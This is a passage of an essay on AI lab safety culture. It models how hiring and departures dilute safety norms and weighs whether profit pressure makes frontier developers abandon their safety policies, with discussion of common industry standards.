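Safety gains are lost more slowly when people who remember why a rule exists leave. By early October, Heidecke, Bakalar, David Robinson and the three dismissed researchers had all left OpenAI. Suppose the engineer who insisted on monitoring every large training run leaves, and her successor joins a year after the attack on Hugging Face. He sees a 20% overhead and a long record without incidents, and a competitor has just released a better model. Even if he is careful, he might switch the monitors off.

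### How hiring dilutes a norm

Growth can dilute a norm even when nobody leaves. Suppose a share *s* of staff hold a norm, headcount grows by a proportion *g* in each release cycle, and a share *a* of newcomers adopt the norm. For every 100 existing employees, 100*s* hold the norm and 100*g* people join, of whom 100*ga* adopt it. After one cycle, the share of staff who hold the norm is therefore (*s* + *ga*)/(1 + *g*).

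Subtracting *a* from both sides shows that the difference between the share in the whole company and the share among newcomers is divided by 1 + *g* in every cycle. After *n* cycles, the share in the whole company is *a* + (*s* − *a*)/(1 + *g*)^*n*, which approaches the share among newcomers as *n* grows.

The table assumes that 80% of staff hold the norm at the start and that the company grows by 15% per cycle. Both figures are invented. The growth is fast, since at 78 days per cycle the company would double in size in about 13 months.

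| Newcomers who adopt the norm | After one cycle | After five cycles | After ten cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| 60% | 77% | 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 85% | 88% |

In the first row, those who hold the norm become a minority after seven cycles, or about a year and a half, although none of them has left or changed their mind. If better induction leads 60% of newcomers to adopt the norm instead of 30%, the share of staff who hold it after five cycles is 70% instead of 55%. Slower hiring works about as well. With growth of 5% per cycle, the share after five cycles is 69%, even if only 30% of newcomers adopt the norm.

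Departures speed up the decline. Suppose in each cycle 5% of existing staff leave, and the company hires enough people to replace them and still grow by 15%. If the people who leave are typical of the company, the share in the first row falls to 49% after five cycles. If they all hold the norm, as one might expect when people resign over safety, it falls to 43%.

The calculation leaves out the influence of colleagues. If each newcomer copied an existing employee chosen at random, *a* would equal *s* and the norm would never fade. Newcomers probably learn the norm from their own team and, like the workers in Zohar's factories, from their immediate boss. A new engineer may therefore learn much more from a first launch under a team lead who refuses to go ahead with a test missing than from a training course. But a company that doubles in 13 months needs many new team leads, and some of them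 will be recent arrivals themselves.

### Do profit-seeking developers always revert?

Some critics think that induction won't help, because the company's need for money will eventually outweigh safety. Gallagher recalls a prediction from July 2024 that developers would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. The critics argue that a company needs billions of dollars for computing power to stay at the frontier, and its investors expect a return. If it gives up profit for safety, they can fund a competitor instead. The developers that remain at the frontier will therefore behave like ordinary profit-seeking businesses, whatever their founders intended, and will keep their internal policies only as long as their leaders find them convenient. If so, people who join a developer to improve its policies are wasting effort that would do more good in government.

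Investors do have this kind of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back within a week. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". He thinks regulation can alter that outcome by changing what is profitable, but he does not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

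Amodei accepts part of this. In September he warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom", which he hopes to replace with competition over safety. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Evidence from 2026 partly supports him. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, roughly one and a half of OpenAI's release cycles, but evidently stayed at the frontier, since Karpf described it in September as winning the race.

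Investors also did not punish caution, contrary to the argument's prediction. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. People bought the shares anyway, though this is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay.

Defenders of the argument can reply that these delays were good business. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face might have hurt OpenAI more than stopping training for 11 days in September did, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. That may well be true, but if caution can be good business, profit-seeking developers will not always revert. They would probably keep the precautions that are cheap, that customers can see, or that competitors also have to take. Anthropic's pledge to pause was potentially very expensive and bound nobody else, so it was an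 obvious one to drop. The Mythos delay fits this version of the argument less well, because no competitor had to wait too. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers always revert.

Even if the argument were right about profit, it wouldn't show that work inside developers is wasted. The employees who draft a developer's framework largely decide what California can enforce under SB 53, and OpenAI's own testers stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The argument is a stronger case against relying on promises that a company can withdraw on its own.

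Gallagher similarly concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. OpenAI argues for common standards partly because it had to decide on its autumn pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

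Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed an agreed level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Until outsiders can verify such figures, a developer that stops at the agreed level won't know whether its competitors have stopped there too.
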